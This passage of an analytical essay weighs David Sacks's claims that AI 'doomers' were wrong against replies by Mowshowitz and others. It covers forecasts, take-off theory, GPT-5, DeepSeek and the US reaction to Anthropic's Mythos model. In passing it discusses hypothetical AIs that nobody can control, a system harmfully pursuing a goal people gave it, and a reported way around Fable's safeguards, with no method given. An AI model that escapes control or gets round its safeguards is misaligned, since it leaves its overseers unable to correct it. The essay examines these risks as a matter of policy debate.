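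Krishnan next asked why funders such as Open Philanthropy pay for most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Mowshowitz answered that hardly anyone else wants to. He would like the US government to run a forecasting department, and regretted that it had cut the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the closest thing it had. His answer explains the shortage of funders but does not make the forecasters more independent. Sacks had pointed out in mid-2025 that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Amodei's sister, another of Anthropic's founders. An outsider may reasonably hesitate to treat Anthropic and Open Philanthropy as independent sources, although the marriage does not make any forecast wrong.

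Krishnan also wanted forecasts from people in other walks of life. Mowshowitz compared this to asking non-physicists to build models in physics, then admitted that outsiders had already tried. Several experiments had asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, and they were far less alarmed than he was. He called their answers "Obvious Nonsense" and partly blamed bad incentives. But he said that if they had forecast a 50% chance of doom and advanced AI by 2031, his side would have been "shouting it from the rooftops", so he had to count their actual forecasts against his view.

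Mowshowitz relied on a principle called conservation of expected evidence. It says that a person's belief before a test must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after it, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is very dangerous, and that superforecasters are equally likely to be alarmed or calm. If alarm would raise the estimate to 60%, calm must lower it to 20%. Mowshowitz did not say how far the actual result had moved him, so it is hard to know how much he conceded.

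Krishnan said safety groups should engage more with critics. He named Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic. Mowshowitz noted that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of AI's research abilities, and that Kapoor had hosted a panel at The Curve. He refuses to engage with Weiss-Blatt, whom he accuses of arguing in bad faith. He agreed that safety groups could engage more with critics, and that some of their researchers should talk to ordinary users much more. But users can only describe today's systems, and much of the research concerns future ones.

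Krishnan's last argument was that people could have raised similar fears about earlier technologies. Someone studying PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in 1997 could have decided that search engines would help people make biological weapons. Others could have predicted doom from the growth of computing power in the 1980s. Mowshowitz agreed that stopping either technology would have been terrible, but said that almost nobody raised such alarms then, whereas many people raise them about AI. He had worried about AI himself in the 2000s, long before the current systems existed.

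Counting worried people is a weak reply to someone who has just argued that they share an outlook and a funder. Mowshowitz's better answer is that developers are deliberately building minds that may surpass human ones and turning them into agents, which nobody was trying to do with a search engine. Krishnan would still be right that a study looking only for possible misuse will find some in nearly any powerful tool.

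Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded more than Mowshowitz did. He agreed that parts of the AI safety field had fixated on very short timelines and very high chances of doom, and that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise. He also said that the field had lobbied and had influenced the Biden administration in particular, perhaps too much in some people's view.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

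In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two very different groups could support the same ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists thought drinking was wrong and gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, while bootleggers profited from having no legal competition on Sundays. Jason Calacanis, another All-In host, made much the same point in mid-2025 when he suggested that true believers, companies hoping to be among the few winners, and people with a political ideology could all be pushing for AI rules together.

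Anthropic is a harder case because its founders hold the belief and also own shares in the company. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk had little downside for the company for five years and helped set its product apart. Palihapitiya described how money might reinforce the belief. Funding rounds let staff sell some of their shares, so they grow rich while holding a particular view of AI and become surer of it. This is plausible, though he offered no evidence that it had changed anyone's mind, and it applies just as well to venture capitalists who profit from optimism about AI.

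Clark's sincerity is therefore no defence against the charge of regulatory capture, but it rules out the simplest version of Sacks's story, in which Anthropic made up the fear to get the rules.

### Did Sacks know he was wrong?

To show that Sacks lied, Mowshowitz would have to show that Sacks knew his claims were false. For this, he relied on Sacks's position and noted that Sacks had made similar claims before. He even ruled out "bullshitting", which means talking without caring what is true.

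This infers what Sacks knew from the job he held. Officials are often wrong about their own field, and "principally responsible" is a judgment about causes that he could have got wrong. Better evidence would be a briefing that contradicted him, a private admission, or a correction he had accepted and then ignored. The closest evidence is two public remarks by Sacks. Eleven days earlier he had explained the state bills without mentioning Anthropic, and in mid-2025 he had said Anthropic's people believed in the danger. Mowshowitz used neither remark in his October reply. They would not have proved a lie, because Sacks may have changed his mind about the bills, and people who believe in a danger can still spread too much fear of it.

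Mowshowitz was also less charitable to Sacks than he wanted others to be to Clark. He treated Clark's willingness to say something strange in public as a sign that Clark believed it. By the same reasoning, Sacks probably believes his accusation, since he repeated it for more than a year, in office and after leaving it, while critics attacked him for it. Mowshowitz also cited the interests of venture capital as a reason to suspect Sacks, but rejected the inference that Anthropic's fundraising showed bad faith.

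Some of this difference is justified. Clark was making forecasts, and honest people disagree widely about those, while Sacks was describing recent events that he could have checked. That is a good reason to call Sacks careless, but it isn't enough to call him a liar.

Mowshowitz is more convincing when he argues that Sacks wanted to turn a bipartisan issue into a partisan one so that other Republicans would oppose any rules on AI. Sacks had come close to saying so. In mid-2025 he told his podcast audience that he wanted to expose the movement because many Republicans did not realize who was funding it. He called the funders "Trump haters" and said they needed to be "Loomered", a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist who campaigns to have people she considers disloyal to Trump removed from their jobs. This was an appeal to party loyalty, although Sacks may well have believed what he said.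 He could also point to two senior Biden officials on AI, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had gone to work for Anthropic, though the company had also hired Republican-aligned policy staff.

As evidence that the issue was bipartisan, Mowshowitz wrote that polls "consistently show almost no partisan split". He did not name a poll there, but earlier in the same newsletter he discussed a survey in which people across party lines wanted AI companies held liable for harm. He thought voters wanted far too much liability, so he was not just citing opinions he shared.

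Mowshowitz asked readers on every side not to "take the bait", yet he introduced Sacks's post by writing "lying and fearmongering" next to Sacks's name. He did much better with Krishnan, who shared many of Sacks's views. Although he disagreed with most of Krishnan's post, he presented it as a far better way to argue and answered its questions one at a time.

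## Did the doomers' predictions fail?

On August 9, 2025, Sacks made his full case that the doomers had been wrong, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, and Sacks's quarrel with Clark was still two months away. His October post about Anthropic, as Mowshowitz quoted it, did not mention failed predictions. He probably returned to the subject in an interview a16z released on November 3, since the episode notes for a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation* list segments called "When AGI?" and "Polytheistic AI".

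Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted the August post in full. Its argument runs like this:

1. The doomers predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a "godlike superintelligence".
2. Instead, the leading models get similar scores on benchmarks, companies keep overtaking each other, and models are developing different strengths.
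3. Models still cannot set their own goals. People have to give them context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process.
4. So the doomers were wrong.

Sacks praised "strong improvement" across the top AI companies and called the situation "Goldilocks", with five American firms competing at the frontier and open models offering 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. He thought the most likely dystopia was a merger of corporate and state power, which is harder to bring about when there are several strong companies. He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended. With those caveats, his post supports the claim that no take-off had happened by August 2025, which is much weaker than its opening sentence, "The Doomer narratives were wrong".

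The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones, and he found the replies to Sacks unconvincing. He was not hostile to Anthropic's concerns, though, and Mowshowitz noted in October that Cowen had found Clark's speech remarkable.

### Whose predictions, and by when?

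Sacks named no doomer and quoted no forecast, which makes his claim hard to test. The closest match is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) explains that the scenario's timeline begins with coding agents and leads to AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz discussed this and several other dated forecasts in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). One came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry who had just said in the New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking.

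| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | June–September 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AGI possible in 2027, with a median of 2028 | 2027–2028 |
| Clark | August 2025 | Powerful AI "buildable" by the end of 2026 | December 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | September 2025 | AGI around 2031, a date he held loosely | 2031 |
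| Marcus | By September 2025 | AGI in roughly 8–15 years | 2033–2040 |

None of these deadlines had fully passed when Sacks wrote his post. Amodei's passed a month later without his forecast coming true. Mowshowitz called the forecast "definitively false" and estimated that AI was writing about 40% of code and 20–25% of the code that went into production. He had said in March that he would bet against Amodei, and he later faulted himself for not having been more sceptical. He thought Amodei had mostly misjudged how quickly programmers would adopt the tools. A reader replied that Amodei had never made clear whether he meant code at Anthropic or everywhere. That is a poor defence, because it is hard to hold anyone to a forecast this vague.

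This failed forecast is the best example Sacks could have used, and it's a good reason to discount Anthropic's other predicted dates. But it was about programming, and it's weak evidence about whether AI will eventually take over AI research.

Mowshowitz also doubted Clark's timeline. On August 31 someone asked Clark whether Anthropic still expected transformative AI by the end of 2026. Clark said things were "pretty well on track" for the kind of system Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, with many copies running in 2027. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if that happened, and was surprised that Amodei's earlier misses had not changed Clark's mind. He added that he could see treating full AGI in 2026 as effectively impossible.

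Forecasters who expected slow progress also did badly, though Sacks counted only the doomers' misses. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They gave it a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The superforecasters also gave chances of between 7% and 20% to the scores that models reached on three standard benchmarks by June 2025. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a 2% event happens 2% of the time, but these forecasters underestimated progress on all four questions.

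### Can a take-off follow a close race?

Mowshowitz replied directly to the August post in one sentence of *AI #129* (2025), complaining that Sacks kept declaring the doomers wrong because "the predicted consequences of things that haven't happened yet, haven't happened yet".

In September he compared such claims to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a great-power war had been a fever dream. He also imagined someone who hears in November 2019 that Covid is coming, knows nobody who has it by February 2020, and calls it a false alarm. Both comparisons use warnings that came true, but people who predicted disasters that never happened could have made the same defence. The comparisons show only that a quiet period does not refute a warning about a later event.

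The theory of rapid take-off holds that the leader's advantage will compound once AI can do most of the work of AI research. The race might be close until then, and it might also be close if no take-off ever comes. Suppose that a close race in 2025 was 80% likely if a take-off lay ahead and 90% likely if it did not. Someone who had started at even odds should then lower their estimate of a take-off from 50% to about 47%. These numbers are only illustrative, but Sacks's evidence should likewise shift opinion slightly, and more for anyone who had expected one company to pull away early. Mowshowitz conceded that the competition was "closer than one would have expected".

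Sacks wrote that companies should not be able to keep overtaking each other if one of them achieves rapid take-off. That is right, and because they were still overtaking each other in August 2025, none had achieved it by then. Krishnan, whose doubts about AI forecasters came up in the dispute over Clark's speech, went further and called imminent AGI "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz thought this reasonable if "imminent" meant the next six months or a year, but wrong over the few years that matter for policy. He also wondered what Sacks and Krishnan thought of a prediction by Calacanis, Sacks's podcast co-host, that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. Mowshowitz thought doing so would take superintelligence.

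Sacks's argument also assumes that the danger comes from a single runaway model. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI that destroys everyone. Such a balance would help prevent the outcome Sacks feared most, in which one company or government controls everything. But it protects people only if they keep control of their own AIs. Several AIs that nobody can control would not be safe just because they were evenly matched, and companies in a tight race have less time for testing.

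In *AI #129* Mowshowitz recommended an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. His main criticism was that the essay described only one of many ways superintelligence could kill everyone, so readers might think they would be safe if they could prevent that one. By 2026 he was weighing the dangers of one dominant AI against those of many AIs, in an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast titled *Pick Your Poison*.

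The point about goals is no more reassuring, because the boat in Clark's speech did not set its own objective either. A more capable system could do harm in the same way while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

Sacks had shown some of this concern himself. In 2024 he called AGI "a potential successor species" and found it unsettling that OpenAI's explicit mission was to build it. So his August post makes most sense as a claim that AGI is further off than the doomers think. That position is reasonable, but a few months of close competition could not prove it.

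### GPT-5 and DeepSeek

Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 had given Washington a false impression of how fast AI was improving. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he argued that people had overrated r1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, because of its well-designed free app, lucky timing and a misleading story that it cost only $6 million. He argued that they then underrated GPT-5 because OpenAI botched the launch, many users judged the model by its fastest and weakest version, and the name led them to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

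OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company could have built another giant model but did not have enough chips to serve it to everyone who would want it. OpenAI had also released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, so GPT-5 looked like a small improvement over the model before it even though it was a large improvement over GPT-4. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, thought that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than they had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

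This is a good answer to people who said that AI had hit a wall, but Sacks hadn't said that. Mowshowitz accused him of pushing the idea that all the models are about the same and "aren't improving", though Sacks's August post had praised their improvement. Part of the rebuttal supports Sacks's description of leapfrogging. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each had the best model at various times, and that he had changed his main model several times that year, usually to one from a different company.

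Sacks had made a similar argument about DeepSeek in June 2025, when he wrote that nobody had been caught more off guard by r1 than the doomers. He attributed four claims to them, and Mowshowitz answered each one:

- **The United States was years ahead.** Mowshowitz said it was still ahead, although China had narrowed the gap. He compared Sacks to someone who hears that Alice is two miles ahead of Bob and calls this false once Bob catches up.
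- **China's leaders did not care much about AI.** Mowshowitz said they hadn't, and that DeepSeek had surprised them too. They cared more afterwards.
- **China would put stability before disruption.** He thought it still did, far more than America.
- **If America slowed down, China would too.** America never slowed down, so nobody had tested this. Mowshowitz added that most of the people Sacks meant had only said that the two countries should discuss it.

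The last answer is the strongest, because a conditional prediction that hasn't been tested cannot have "turned out" wrong. The first is weaker, because if DeepSeek could nearly catch up within months, anyone who had spoken of a lead of years had probably overestimated it. Mowshowitz also said that many worried people had been following DeepSeek before r1 and expected something like it, but he did not name them.

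### After the August post

Most of the forecasts in the table have not had time to fail. As of December 2026, only Amodei's deadline has passed. Clark's is at the end of the month, and the other three are later.

Sacks has some support from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In October 2025 Karpathy argued on a podcast that coding agents would not bring about a take-off as soon as *AI 2027* predicted, and FutureSearch quotes him as seeing "some over-prediction going on in the industry". But he was disputing the date, which doesn't rule out a later take-off.

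By Sacks's account, the race also stayed close, which would mean Anthropic had no runaway lead. Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that in the spring of 2026 Sacks argued OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had announced only weeks earlier.

Comparing two companies' models cannot rule out a take-off, though. A take-off would need each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, so testing for one means measuring how much AI speeds up research inside the labs and whether that gain grows with each new model.

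### The administration changes its view

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. President Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes how the administration's position changed in the spring of 2026. Officials came to see Anthropic's Mythos model as a national security risk because of its hacking ability. The White House opposed the company's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120 and began discussing a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their new models.

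Sacks was less impressed. Before comparing Mythos with GPT-5.5, he had played it down by saying Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem, according to Hyperdimensional. On June 2 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences. But soon afterwards, officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards on Fable, a commercial version of Mythos, and imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check which users were American, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. A later version of Fable was publicly available by November.

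Ball, who is sympathetic to the administration, called the episode opaque. He thought officials had judged a technical question in a hurry and with a grudge against Anthropic, which was also fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. So the controls are poor evidence of how dangerous Fable was. The earlier reaction to Mythos is more informative, because it came from people who had dismissed such warnings a year before. But they were worried about hacking, and their change of mind does not make a take-off more likely.

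It does weaken Sacks's claim that close competition is reassuring. Sacks said OpenAI had a model that matched Mythos, and he praised the company for releasing it widely because defenders could use it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, expected the same hacking abilities to appear across the industry. If they were right, close competition had given several companies a dangerous capability within months, without any model having to pull far ahead of the others.
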